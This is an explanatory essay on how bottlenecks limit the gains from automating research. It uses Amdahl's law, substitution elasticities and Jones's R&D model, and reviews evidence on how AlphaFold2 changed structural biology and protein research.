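# What the automation of other sciences shows about automating AI research

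## How one slow task limits a whole line of research

Scientists have long used machines such as telescopes, microscopes and computers, but in the past decade they have begun to hand over work that used to need trained judgement or very long calculation. Artificial intelligence (AI) programs, which learn from data, now predict the shapes of proteins, forecast the weather, propose new materials and drugs, run laboratory experiments and prove theorems. Several of them work faster than any human team could, but this does not necessarily speed up the science around them. The experience of these fields can inform AI companies and governments, which now face the question of how much AI research would speed up if AI systems did most of the work. The same question arises for alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems act as their developers intend.

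Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, predicted in 2024 that AI would let biologists make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2025) contrasts this forecast with the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would add at most 0.66% to economy-wide productivity over ten years, which leaves out any change in how science works. Much of the economists' caution rests on the observation that a research project depends on nearly all of its many tasks, and a tool that speeds up one task doesn't speed up the others.

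### The tasks of research

A line of research, meaning all the projects that pursue one outcome, has roughly six tasks. Researchers choose a question, then propose candidates, which may be hypotheses, molecules or routes to a proof. They predict or simulate how the candidates would behave, run experiments, check the results, and put what survives to use. Agrawal and colleagues instead use four stages (question, idea, design and testing) and add that real projects often return from a later stage to an earlier one. Few such lists include putting results to use, but this task can delay the benefits of all the others. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, a post from the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, argues that even a large number of new ideas might do little for growth if ideas spread slowly from one firm to the next.

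AI has entered different fields at different points on the list:

- In protein science, AlphaFold, a program from the company Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's folded shape from its sequence of amino acids.
- In weather forecasting, learned models predict the coming state of the atmosphere and so replace a long physical simulation.
- In mathematics, systems such as AlphaProof propose proofs in a form that a separate program can check.
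- In materials science, DeepMind's GNoME proposes crystals that ought to be stable.
- In laboratory chemistry, software chooses the next experiment and robots carry it out.
- In drug research, models propose and screen molecules before anyone tests them in cells, animals or patients.

In *Automating the Practice of Science*, Musslick, Bartlett and colleagues (2024) name four things that make a research task hard to automate: poor or scattered inputs, a search too large to compute, a need for difficult hardware, and a goal that nobody can state precisely. Choosing a research question is hard to automate because it draws on scattered inputs, such as colleagues' opinions, news and funding calls, and because scientists disagree about what makes a question good. Invasive brain recordings are hard to automate because of the hardware they need. Predicting a structure from a sequence is among the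 easiest scientific tasks to automate, because it has a large archive of solved examples and a clear measure of error.

A *bottleneck* is a task that sets the pace of the whole process, so speeding up other tasks helps little. A tool is a *substitute* for a task it replaces and a *complement* to a task it makes easier or more useful. One tool can be both. In economics, statistical software replaced hand calculation and also made a well-chosen question more valuable, because an economist could now get the answer the same afternoon. As Charles Jones (2026) observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, computers invert matrices almost instantly, but someone must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

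"Checking" covers several activities that automation affects very differently. *Verification* compares a result with a stated rule. *Validation* tests whether a result holds in the world or serves its purpose. A *proxy measure* is a quick measurement that people use in place of the outcome that matters. Suppose a team wants a drug that helps patients with a certain cancer live longer. A chemist verifies the drug by confirming that the powder in the vial matches the molecule and purity specified in the order. Doctors use a proxy when they scan patients after eight weeks to see whether the tumours have shrunk, because shrinkage shows earlier than any effect on survival. A trial validates the drug if it shows that patients who took it lived longer than patients who did not. A pure drug that shrinks tumours may still not help patients live longer. Faster computers may shorten the chemist's work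 or the reading of the scans, but they do not make the survival data arrive sooner.

### Amdahl's law

The basic arithmetic of bottlenecks comes from computer engineering. In 1967 Gene Amdahl, a designer of mainframe computers, argued that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that processors can share. The argument works for any sequence of tasks. Let a project take one unit of time, and let a share s of that time go to tasks that a new tool makes k times faster. Those tasks now take s/k. The others still take 1 − s. The project as a whole takes (1 − s) + s/k, so its speed rises by a factor of

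1 / ((1 − s) + s/k).

As k grows without limit, s/k shrinks to zero and the factor approaches 1/(1 − s), so no improvement in the tool can raise the factor above that limit.

If a task takes up 20% of a project's time and a program makes it instant, the whole project speeds up by a factor of 1/0.8, or 1.25, so a five-year project takes four years. If the program made the task only ten times faster, the factor would already be 1.22.

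| Share of the project's time that the tool speeds up | Tool twice as fast | Tool ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.26 | 10 |

For a tool that is already ten times faster, a wider reach is worth far more than extra speed.

The law assumes that tasks follow one another, that a project needs as much of each task as before, and that the laboratory keeps its people and money on the same tasks. Research only partly meets these assumptions. For example, good predictions can change how much experimenting a project needs. A team that can discard bad candidates on a computer may run a third as many experiments, so the tool shortens the experimental work without doing any of it. But the team may also end up with a thousand promising candidates instead of ten, and then the experiments take longer.

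### The elasticity of substitution

Economists have a more flexible formula, which lets one input stand in for another to some degree. Let X₁ be the amount of one research input, say computed predictions, X₂ the amount of another, say experiments, and a the weight of the first. Output is

Y = [ a·X₁^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a)·X₂^((σ−1)/σ) ]^(σ/(σ−1)).

The number σ, the *elasticity of substitution*, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If predictions become 10% cheaper relative to experiments, a laboratory that minimises its costs raises its ratio of predictions to experiments by roughly 10% times σ. The formula is called the constant-elasticity form because σ is the same at every mix of inputs.

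A great deal depends on whether σ lies above or below 1. Above 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is positive, the first term grows for as long as X₁ grows, and enough predictions can make up for any shortage of experiments. Below 1, the exponent is negative. A very large number raised to a negative power is close to zero, so the first term disappears as X₁ grows, and output approaches

(1−a)^(σ/(σ−1)) · X₂.

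That is a finite number, and only more experiments can raise it. With equal weights and σ = 0.5, both exponents equal −1 and the formula reduces to Y = 1/(0.5/X₁ + 0.5/X₂), the harmonic mean of the two inputs. One unit of each gives an output of 1. If experiments stay at one unit and predictions become unlimited, output only doubles, to 1/0.5 = 2. With σ = 0.2, it would rise by only 19%.

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti of Stanford use the same form for whole economies and call the scarce tasks "weak links". In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that the United States would have lost 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023 if businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, even with machines improving as they did at the tasks already automated. This fits the pattern of Amdahl's law, in which the share of tasks automated matters more than how fast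 machines do them. The estimate is uncertain, because they dated the automation of tasks by querying ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a measurement they call heroic, and the draft is preliminary.

Some models of science put no cap on the gain from improving one stage. Agrawal and colleagues multiply the productivities of their four stages together, which implies an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1. Taken literally, their formula means that a tenfold gain in any one stage makes science ten times as productive, although a stage that barely functions still lowers the total. Two economists could agree on everything AI can do in a laboratory and still disagree about its effect by orders of magnitude because one sets σ at 1 and the other at 0.5.

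### Benjamin Jones's model

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, built the constant-elasticity form into a model of a laboratory with a fixed budget. (He teaches at Northwestern University and is a different economist from Charles Jones.) Z is the outcome that the research should improve, such as survival with a heart condition, and Ż is its rate of improvement:

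Ż = ζ · Z^φ · [ ∫₀¹ r(j)^θ dj ]^(1/θ), with θ < 0.

The integral runs over all research tasks, indexed from 0 to 1, and r(j) is the amount of task j that gets done. The constant ζ sets the scale. The exponent φ is positive if progress makes further progress easier and negative if it makes further progress harder. The model represents AI with three quantities.

Machines can perform a share γ of the tasks. For those tasks, r(j) = m(j)·x(j), where m(j) is the machine's productivity at task j and x(j) is the capital the laboratory puts into it. For the rest, r(j) = H·l(j), where H is human productivity and l(j) is the labour put into the task. "Machines" include centrifuges and telescopes as well as AI.

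The productivity of machines at their tasks is M, an average over all the m(j):

M = [ (1/γ) ∫₀^γ m(j)^(θ/(1−θ)) dj ]^((1−θ)/θ).

When θ is negative, this average gives more weight to the tasks machines do worst. Ordinary test scores therefore overstate AI's ability as a researcher. A score of 98% counts each right answer separately, but research tasks depend on one another, like the parts of a rocket, which can fail completely if 2% of them are faulty.

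The parameter θ measures the strength of bottlenecks, with lower values meaning stronger ones. It is related to the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, by θ = (σ−1)/σ. At θ = −1, the elasticity is 0.5 and tasks combine by the harmonic mean, as component speeds do in Amdahl's law.

Suppose first that machines improve at the tasks they already do and take over no new ones. If M rises by a factor λ, progress speeds up by

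η = [ 1 − (1 − λ^(−b))·sX ]^(−1/b), where b = θ/(θ−1)

and sX is the share of the research budget that goes on machines. Official statistics put labour at about two thirds of research spending, which leaves about one third for sX. With θ = −1 and infinitely productive machines, progress runs (2/3)^(−2) = 2.25 times faster. Amdahl's law with the same one-third share gives only 1.5. The difference comes from money. Once the machine tasks cost nothing, the laboratory can move that third of its budget to its people, and spending on human tasks rises from two thirds of the budget to all of it, which is another factor of 1.5. If AI accounts for only half of the machine tasks, and the rest belongs to instruments, materials and buildings, the gain falls to 1.44.

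Now let machines also take over human tasks, so that people keep only a fraction ρ of what they do today. The speed-up becomes

ϑ = [ λ^(−b) · ((1 − ρ(1−γ))/γ) · sX + ρ(1 − sX) ]^(−1/b).

Jones calculates this effect assuming θ = −1, a third of spending on machines, and machines already performing half of all tasks. If AI took over a quarter of the human tasks and did them infinitely well, progress would run 4 times faster. If it took over 90% of them, progress would run 225 times faster. Jones calls AI "transformative" if it speeds up progress tenfold, which requires it to take over about half of the human tasks, however well it does them. If it took over 60%, machines would have to become about 100 times more productive to reach that threshold; at 80%, they would have to become about 10 times more productive. Even if machines took over every task, progress would run only 2.25 times faster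 at their present productivity, and it would not speed up at all if they were barely cheaper than the people they replaced.

These figures depend on the value of θ, and the evidence for −1 is thinner than their precision suggests. It comes mainly from a 2019 study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones, who estimated θ in hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found it below zero in all of them, with a median near −1. But they measured how output varies with the people on a research team, and how well one colleague makes up for another may be a poor guide to how well a thousand predictions make up for a missing experiment. In AI research the scarce input may be computing power, and the elasticity there needs to be estimated separately.

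The rest of the case for strong bottlenecks is historical. In a talk published as the San Francisco Fed's *AI in Research & Development* (2026), Jones pointed out that computing per dollar has improved by a factor of around 10^17 in fifty years, while average productivity in the economy has roughly tripled. Statistical software does in seconds what would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics has seen no comparable leap in understanding, though he granted that such a leap is hard to measure. He described AlphaFold similarly, as a large gain on one step of drug design that leaves many experimental steps to do. These examples count against an elasticity above 1, but they don't show whether it is closer to 0.5 or, say, 0.8. With equal weights, the formulas above cap output at 2 for an elasticity of 0.5 and at 16 for 0.8.

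### Whether the shares stay fixed

All of these calculations start from a given list of tasks, each with a given share, and critics object that people will change the list. In a blog post about Jones and Tonetti's model, *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor accepts that some work, such as dementia care and professional sport, may resist automation for a long time, but denies that growth depends on it. The blogger expects AI to outdo people by about 2030 at whichever tasks growth does need, an argument that depends on a forecast about general-purpose robots. Coey (2026) makes an argument that needs no such forecast in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*. In Jones and Tonetti's model, new ideas raise productivity across all tasks at once, but in practice improving the worst bottleneck brings the largest rewards, so inventors will work on that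 first.

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) gives the most exact version of the objection. It models work as an ordered series of steps and lets a firm join neighbouring steps into an AI "chain", in which a person verifies only the final output. For example, a data scientist might fetch data, build an analysis and draft a report. Whether AI does only the drafting or all three steps, the person checks only the draft, at the same cost. Each step added to the chain lowers the chance that the result is right (three steps that are each 95% reliable all succeed 86% of the time), but a person no longer has to do or check that step separately. A firm may therefore give AI a step that a person would do better, because AI already does the steps on either side.

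The share of tasks open to AI can overstate or understate the benefit of automation, because automating ten steps in a row may help far more than automating ten scattered ones. *Workflows and Automation*, a working paper by the economist Philip Trammell, reaches a similar result for a different reason. People learn from doing related tasks, so automating the first few in a cluster adds little or nothing, and automating the rest adds more. There is some evidence that AI does tasks in chains in practice, though it doesn't come from laboratory research. Demirer and colleagues compared records of AI use with the order of steps in documented business processes and in occupations. They found that AI does consecutive steps more often than chance would produce, and does a smaller share of the steps when those suited to it are scattered. They had to use a language model to generate the order of tasks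 in occupations, but they tested the results against other orderings.

Jones and Tonetti answer part of the objection by defining tasks broadly enough that they persist when methods change. Farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor, and each new method counts as higher productivity at the same task. Under this definition, a reorganised laboratory has a larger γ or M and still obeys the formula. They add that when tasks are complements, adding a new one can lower output because it can hold up the rest. New tools do create such tasks. The economist Bronwyn Hall, in a comment that Jones cites, notes that computers transformed key tasks in particle physics while the share of important tasks that physicists perform themselves stayed high.

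The objection shows that the way researchers spend their time today can't be used with Amdahl's law to calculate how much AI can ever help. The share of time each task takes will change, perhaps quickly in fields where AI can do many adjacent steps. But the steps AI cannot speed up still limit overall progress. Even Demirer and colleagues assume that every step must be completed before there is any output, which is stricter than an elasticity of 0.5. Their chains save human effort because someone can judge the final product easily, which is a reasonable assumption for a business report. A laboratory can likewise drop an assay once a program predicts its outcome well enough. If the aim is for patients to live longer, though, the final check is a clinical trial, and joining the earlier steps together does not shorten it.

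## Predicted protein structures

Protein science offers a fairly direct test of whether laboratories stop doing an experiment once a program can predict its result. Until 2021, a biologist who wanted to know a protein's shape had to measure it, use someone else's measurement, or make do with the shape of a closely related protein. In July 2021, Google DeepMind released AlphaFold2 with several hundred thousand predicted shapes that anyone could download. Economists have tracked what experimenters, other biologists and drug researchers did after the release.

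### From sequence to shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 standard kinds. A typical chain has several hundred of them, each called a residue. The chain folds into a shape that determines much of what the protein can do, such as which molecules it binds and where a drug might attach. The order of the amino acids is cheap to find because it follows from the DNA, and public databases hold hundreds of millions of sequences. But the economists Hill and Stein (2026) estimate in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* that finding one structure by experiment costs $100,000 or more and takes months to years. By their count, experimenters had solved about 130,000 distinct structures since the 1970s, covering fewer than 0.1% of known proteins.

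Christian Anfinsen's work established by 1973 that a protein's amino acid sequence contains the information it needs to fold under the right conditions. Researchers then spent decades trying to learn the mapping from sequence to shape, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recounts. One obstacle was the number of possible shapes. In 1969 the biophysicist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a small protein of 100 amino acids has about 10^47 of them, so trying 10^13 every second would take longer than the age of the universe. Another obstacle, which Mohnen and Gans (2026) describe in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, was that nobody had a reliable way to score the candidates. Many wrong shapes look almost as physically plausible as the right one.

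Before AlphaFold2, the dependable way to predict a protein's structure was to use the known structure of a related protein as a template. This works because two proteins that share more than 30% of their sequence almost always fold the same way. When no relative had a known structure, predictions were poor except for small proteins.

### How AlphaFold2 works

AlphaFold2 gets most of its information from evolution. It first searches databases for related sequences in other species and lines them up, position by position, in a table called a multiple sequence alignment. If residues 20 and 75 touch in the folded protein and carry opposite charges, a mutation that flips one charge weakens the contact, and a later mutation that flips the other can restore it. The two positions therefore tend to change together across many species, which is a clue that they touch even though 54 residues separate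 them in the chain. There are many such clues for a protein with thousands of varied relatives but hardly any for one with few.

The program also uses a second table, which has an entry for every pair of residues and records what the network has inferred about their distance and orientation. It updates both tables through layers of *attention*, an operation that revises each entry using a weighted mixture of other entries, with weights computed from the entries themselves. To revise the entry for residues A and B, for example, the network uses the entries that link each of them to a third residue, C. If A is close to C and C is close to B, then A and B cannot be far apart. After many rounds, the distances in the table are nearly consistent with one another, as distances in a real object must be.

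Another part of the network converts the tables into a structure by giving each residue a position and an orientation in space and then placing its atoms. The program feeds the result back into the network and repeats the process a few times. It never simulates the chain folding. DeepMind trained the network on experimental structures released before 30 April 2018 and on the network's own most confident predictions for sequences whose structures nobody had solved. AlphaFold2 can use the known structure of a related protein as a template but performs nearly as well without one.

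Each prediction comes with estimates of its reliability. The main one, pLDDT, runs from 0 to 100 for each residue and estimates how well the distances around that residue would match an experimental structure. *Monomer structure prediction*, a set of course notes from cambiotraining, gives the usual interpretation: above 90 is very high confidence, 70 to 90 is confident, 50 to 70 is low, and below 50 the stretch probably has no fixed shape. A separate score, the predicted aligned error, estimates how well the program has placed different parts of the protein relative to each other. A protein with two compact halves joined flexibly can have a pLDDT above 90 almost everywhere even though the predicted angle between the halves is close to a guess.

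### The archive and the contest

DeepMind could train such a network because crystallographers had spent fifty years filling a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. Since the 1990s, researchers who want to publish a structure have had to deposit it there. At $100,000 each, the 130,000 distinct structures would have cost roughly $13 billion to measure experimentally.

The field also had an agreed test. Every two years since 1994, the organisers of the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) have gathered structures that experimenters have measured but not yet published. Teams see only the sequences and submit predictions, so nobody can tune a program to the answers. To score a prediction, assessors lay it over the measured structure as closely as possible and find the percentage of residues that fall within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their positions there (an ångström is about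 the width of an atom). The main score is the average of these four percentages. If they are 60%, 80%, 90% and 98%, the score is 82.

CASP's assessors had long treated a score of 90 as equal to experimental accuracy. According to Hill and Stein, winning teams rarely averaged above 40 up to 2016. The first AlphaFold averaged nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold2 nearly 90 in 2020. Data, computing power and better algorithms all mattered, but without the contest it would have been much harder to tell whether a new method was better. The contest needs experimenters to keep supplying unpublished structures, and it needs funding. Greener (2025) reports that CASP has struggled for funding and that Google, whose programs it assesses, gave it temporary relief.

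In July 2021 DeepMind released a database of predicted structures for nearly all human proteins, and a year later it held more than 200 million predictions. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, who led the work, shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. The other half went to David Baker for designing new proteins by computer.

### In what sense the problem is solved

John Moult, who founded CASP, said in 2020 that the problem was solved "in some sense". AlphaFold2 predicts one shape for one chain, usually the protein's default state, which is less than most experimenters want to know. Proteins flex, and many change shape when they bind a drug, a metal ion, a strand of DNA or another protein. An experimenter can choose those conditions, for instance by crystallising the protein with a candidate drug already attached, and see the shape relevant to their question.

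Even for the default shape, a high confidence score does not guarantee accuracy. Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared about 100 predictions with careful experiments. Hill and Stein report that the team estimated about 10% of the residues placed with very high confidence were meaningfully out of place. Berkeley Lab, some of whose scientists took part, says the most confident predictions had about twice the error of high-quality experimental structures. The parts with large errors are unusable for the detailed analysis needed for drug discovery. Paul Adams, one of the team, said that the accuracy a scientist needs depends on the question. Someone comparing protein shapes across evolution can tolerate errors that would ruin a study of how a drug fits into a protein's pocket.

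A high confidence score can also mislead readers about whether a protein has a stable shape. Many human proteins contain disordered regions, which lack a stable shape, and biologists generally assumed that AlphaFold2 would give these regions low scores. Alderson, Pritišanac and colleagues (2023) found that it assigns confident structures to nearly 15% of them. Where they could check against laboratory measurements, AlphaFold2 had often predicted the shape that a region takes only under particular conditions, such as when it binds another molecule. Such a prediction is useful, but a reader who took it at face value would think the region is always folded.

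Later programs address some of these gaps. AlphaFold3, which DeepMind released in 2024 through a restricted server for non-commercial use, predicts complexes of proteins with DNA, RNA, small molecules and ions, so it can predict how a drug binds to its target. Researchers at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria and elsewhere are combining AlphaFold with experimental measurements to model how proteins move, as *Toward Experiment-Guided AlphaFold* describes. Mohnen and Gans argue that such programs make some experiments more valuable, because a model that predicts bound states must be trained on measured ones. It is still hard to tell how much AlphaFold3 has changed laboratory work, because the best evidence on experimenters' behaviour concerns AlphaFold2. Hill and Stein's count of experimental structures stops in March 2024, before AlphaFold3 was released.

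AlphaFold2 predicts a protein's final structure but doesn't explain how the chain folds into it. *Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says that whether biologists now understand folding any better is "a separate question".

### Experiments after 2021

Hill and Stein found that after AlphaFold2's release in July 2021, researchers kept depositing experimental protein structures in the Protein Data Bank at the same rate or slightly faster. The rate should have fallen if predicted structures were a good substitute for measured ones. Researchers also published as many papers on new structures as before, including in *Cell*, *Nature* and *Science*. Near the end of the period studied, over 60% of deposits used data that the team had collected after AlphaFold2's release, so researchers weren't just finishing old projects. The analysis covered 61,638 structures from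 2017 to early 2024, and excluded near-identical structures that a team had deposited together, structures from the Covid-19 virus, and molecules other than proteins.

Experimenters did start using the predictions as an aid. About three quarters of the structures in the sample come from X-ray crystallography, in which researchers grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays through it and record the pattern of scattered rays. The pattern gives the strength of each scattered wave but not its phase, which is the point in its cycle at which it arrived, and reconstructing the shape requires both. Researchers usually get the missing phases by *molecular replacement*. They fit a similar, already solved structure to the data, calculate approximate phases from it, and correct the model until it matches the measurements. This is faster and easier than the alternatives, but it used to require a solved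 structure of a related protein, which as a rule of thumb had to share at least 30% of the sequence.

A predicted structure can also serve as the starting model for molecular replacement. Before AlphaFold2, just under half of the crystal structures of proteins with no detectable solved relative relied on this method. Afterwards, that share rose by 21 percentage points. It rose by 12 points, from a little over 70%, for proteins with a weak match (up to 33% of the sequence), and by only 5 to 7 points for those with closer relatives, where nearly everyone already used the method. Among teams that used molecular replacement and named their starting model, more than half of those without a solved relative had started from an AlphaFold prediction by the end of the period, compared with about 10% of the others. The timing of the increase and its concentration among hard cases strongly suggest that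 AlphaFold caused it.

AlphaFold2 made molecular replacement easier but has hardly increased the total number of structures, probably for two reasons. First, about 87% of the structures in the sample already had a usable relative, so the new starting models helped with only a small share of the work. Second, molecular replacement comes near the end. Before it, a team has to clone the gene, get cells to make the protein, purify it and grow a crystal, and most attempts fail at one of these steps. Mohnen and Gans note that even the Protein Structure Initiative, a large American programme built for speed, carried fewer than 3% of its chosen targets through to a deposited structure. AlphaFold2 sped up one of the later tasks and left the earlier ones much as they were, so by Amdahl's law the overall gain is limited.

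*AI in Science: Emerging evidence from AlphaFold 2* (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025) gives a more favourable picture. This report from the Innovation Growth Lab, which studies innovation policy, draws on 5 million publications, patents, clinical articles and protein structures. It found that researchers who build on AlphaFold2 submit structures at a rate 45% to 49% higher than a baseline of other structural biologists, a larger difference than for other recent advances in the field. Their overall publication rate was only 2.5% higher. Google DeepMind supported the study, and the Innovation Growth Lab states that it kept full control of the method, analysis and report.

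The main weakness of the 45% to 49% figure is that scientists choose whether to adopt a tool. The study matched adopters with similar researchers and controlled for earlier careers, but a laboratory that takes up AlphaFold2 early may also be one that was about to expand. The study presents its results as associations. Even if AlphaFold2 caused the whole difference, the figure could be consistent with Hill and Stein's flat total. About a fifth of the structures that experimenters deposited in 2024 belong to papers citing AlphaFold2. If the teams behind them would have produced about a third fewer without it, the field's total would be only about 7% higher than it would otherwise have been, and a rise of that size could be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between quarters.

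### Which proteins experimenters choose

Even if the total is steady, what people study could have changed. Researchers disagree about whether it has, and the answer matters because later programs will learn from what experimenters deposit now.

In the preprint *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, Sun, Choi and Yin (2026) find that AlphaFold2 drew experimenters towards unfamiliar proteins. They grouped the archive's proteins into clusters with at least 70% of their sequence in common and counted a structure as novel if nobody had deposited one from its cluster more than a year earlier. Before AlphaFold2, the novel share of the average project was falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. After the release it stopped falling, and by late 2024 it was 4.4 points above the old trend. The change was concentrated in papers that cite AlphaFold2 and in proteins it predicts with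 confidence, while papers that don't cite it show no break in the trend. The 4.4-point estimate assumes that the decline would otherwise have continued in a straight line.

Sun and colleagues also found that structures from AlphaFold-citing papers fit their X-ray data slightly worse than others. These projects started with blurrier data, and the difference disappeared when the team compared structures whose data were equally sharp. It is therefore likelier that researchers used AlphaFold2 on harder proteins than that the tool encouraged careless work.

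Mohnen and Gans reach nearly the opposite conclusion about novelty. For about 530,000 proteins, they measured the share of residues that AlphaFold2 predicts with high confidence, and tested whether experimental work grew more after AlphaFold2's release on proteins with a higher share of such residues. For a protein whose residues were all predicted with high confidence, the rate of deposits rose by 41%, and the rate of follow-up deposits on proteins that already had a structure rose by 64%. First structures of unsolved proteins did not increase, and the proteins that were solved for the first time clustered near ones already in the archive. Structures with a new kind of fold became less common. Experimenters produced more structures of proteins in new conformations or with other molecules attached, which AlphaFold2 cannot supply.

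Part of the conflict comes from definitions. Sun and colleagues count a protein that shares half its sequence with a solved one as novel, while Mohnen and Gans count it as close to what is already known. Experimenters may well be starting on new proteins that resemble ones others have already solved. This doesn't explain the whole disagreement, because Sun and colleagues find that the decline in novelty stops precisely where predictions are good, and Mohnen and Gans find no rise in first structures there.

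According to Hill and Stein, Jerry Qian's working paper *AI in the Lab* (2026) finds that structural biologists move away from proteins that AlphaFold2 predicts well, especially those whose structures few other researchers need. One would expect this if predictions partly replace experiments. Hill and Stein looked for the same shift and found very little of it. The average confidence score of the proteins that experimenters solved dropped by only one point after the release. Hill and Stein consider this very small because scores typically vary by about ten points from protein to protein.

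Both results can be true, because Qian compares proteins within narrow classes and Hill and Stein average over the whole archive. Suppose that experimenters solve 100 structures a year, 25 from each of two groups of enzymes, which AlphaFold2 predicts with scores of 95 and 85, and two groups of membrane proteins, which it predicts with scores of 80 and 60. The average score is 80. If the numbers of structures then change to 20, 40, 15 and 25, experimenters have shifted towards the worse-predicted group within both classes. The average is still 80, because enzymes, which have higher scores overall, have risen from 50 structures to 60.

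The one-point drop may also matter more than it seems to. If a tenth of all projects had switched from proteins with a score of 95 to proteins with a score of 85, the average would have fallen by one point. Qian's effect appears for proteins with average scores above 90, so an average over all proteins is a poor way to detect it. Qian's result is harder to reconcile with that of Mohnen and Gans, who find more deposits on well-predicted proteins. Their increase comes from follow-up work on proteins with known structures, so experimenters might be abandoning routine structures of well-predicted proteins while determining more structures that show the important ones in action. That would fit both results, but nobody has tested it directly.

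### Need or habit

Experimental work may have continued simply because structural biologists have spent years learning to grow crystals and run microscopes. Many have tenure, and they may go on solving structures that add little to the predictions. Hill and Stein raise this possibility. Their main evidence against it is that leading journals still publish the structures, but the referees are often structural biologists with the same training, which weakens this evidence. The period studied is also short, so laboratories may still be working through multi-year grants or using multi-million-dollar microscopes they had just bought.

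Changes in the content of the work are better evidence that experimenters are not acting only out of habit. Mohnen and Gans report a shift towards bound structures and alternative conformations, and Qian finds that experimenters avoid well-predicted proteins mainly where few others need the structure. People repeating a routine would have no reason to do either. The quick uptake of predicted starting models also suggests that experimenters change their methods when doing so helps them. Habit could still account for some of the deposits. Estimating how many would require measuring how much an experimental structure helps researchers who already have a good prediction, which none of these studies does.

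### Research that uses structures

Most biologists who need a protein structure don't solve it themselves, and AlphaFold2 spared them a long wait. For instance, the biochemist Andrea Pauli had found Bouncer, a protein on zebrafish eggs that is essential for fertilisation, but her laboratory didn't know how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold predicted the structure of Tmem81, a sperm protein whose structure nobody had solved and whose role in reproduction nobody knew. The team proposed that Bouncer recognises a complex of Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins, and ran further experiments to confirm this.

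To see whether such cases amount to an overall effect, Hill and Stein used *difference-in-differences*, which compares the change in a group that received something new with the change in a group that did not. Their data cover 546,646 proteins from SwissProt, a database in which trained biologists link papers to the proteins they are about. About 8% of these proteins had an experimental structure before July 2021, so researchers learned little from a prediction. The other 92% went from no structure to a predicted one. If AlphaFold2 made no difference, the numbers of papers on the two groups should have kept rising or falling in proportion, as they had from 2017 to 2020.

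The comparison has to be proportional because the solved proteins attracted between 9 and 18 times as many papers each, depending on how one counts papers that cover several proteins. The authors therefore model the expected number of papers on a protein in year t as

exp(α + λ·U + τₜ + κₜ·U),

where U is 1 for an unsolved protein and 0 for a solved one. The term λ captures the permanent gap between the groups and τₜ captures whatever affects all proteins in a given year. What remains, κₜ, is the extra change for unsolved proteins, and exp(κₜ) − 1 expresses it as a percentage. They leave out papers that report structures, to keep the measure to other kinds of research.

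Averaged over 2022 to 2024, research on unsolved proteins rose by 16% to 25% relative to research on solved ones. By 2024 the difference had reached 35% to 40%, which is why the paper's abstract gives a range of 15% to 40%. Papers on unsolved proteins were also about 50% more likely to cite AlphaFold than papers on solved ones, although only about 2% of all the papers cited it. If "solved" also includes any protein with a relative sharing 30% of its sequence, the estimates drop to between 7% and 17%.

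These percentages measure a shift in which proteins researchers study, not a speed-up in research. Hill and Stein's estimates imply that the number of recorded papers per protein fell after 2021, by about 39% for solved proteins and 29% for unsolved ones. Much of that fall is probably because curators take years to enter new papers. But the study's design cannot show whether AlphaFold2 caused extra research or moved existing effort from one set of proteins to another.

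Sun and colleagues found a similar shift in different data, which makes it less likely that SwissProt's curators caused the shift. They used a text-mining program to find genes mentioned in biomedical papers and a language model to judge which papers relied on structural information. By 2025, the share of those papers that dealt with genes without an experimental structure was about 5 percentage points higher than they would have expected from papers that didn't use structures.

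Early drug research shows no such shift so far. Most drugs work by attaching to a protein, so one of the first steps is to test which molecules bind to it. Hill and Stein counted these tests in ChEMBL, a public database, and ran the same comparison. They estimated a 2% relative increase for unsolved proteins, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 22% to a rise of about 34%. An effect as large as the one on basic research could therefore have gone undetected. ChEMBL also misses much of companies' unpublished testing.

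If the effect really is small, Hill and Stein think the more likely reason is that a structure alone doesn't give anyone enough reason to start drug research. Before a company tests molecules against a protein, and long before any clinical trial, someone has to show in cells and animals that the protein matters in a disease. Biologists have barely begun that work for most of the newly predicted proteins. Papers on the role of these proteins in disease have increased sharply since 2023, so drug research may follow once enough of the biology is known. Hill and Stein doubt that experimenters had already solved the structures of all the proteins worth targeting, because a programme of the US National Institutes of Health estimates that drugs could act on as many as 4,500 proteins and that approved drugs target only about 15% of them.

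## Learned weather models and other fast substitutes for simulation

AlphaFold2 saves many biologists from having to measure a protein's structure. In other sciences the slow step is often a simulation, and researchers have built programs that give a similar answer in a fraction of the time. Both kinds of program are *learned surrogates*, machine-learning models trained to reproduce the output of a slower simulation or measurement. A surrogate differs from a theory, whose laws let scientists predict what should happen in conditions nobody has observed. A surrogate learns only the patterns in its training examples, and nobody knows in advance how far beyond those examples its predictions will stay accurate. It also differs from a measurement, which can reveal something no one expected.

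Weather services have tested surrogates more thoroughly than almost anyone else, and they adopted them within about three years.

### Conventional forecasting

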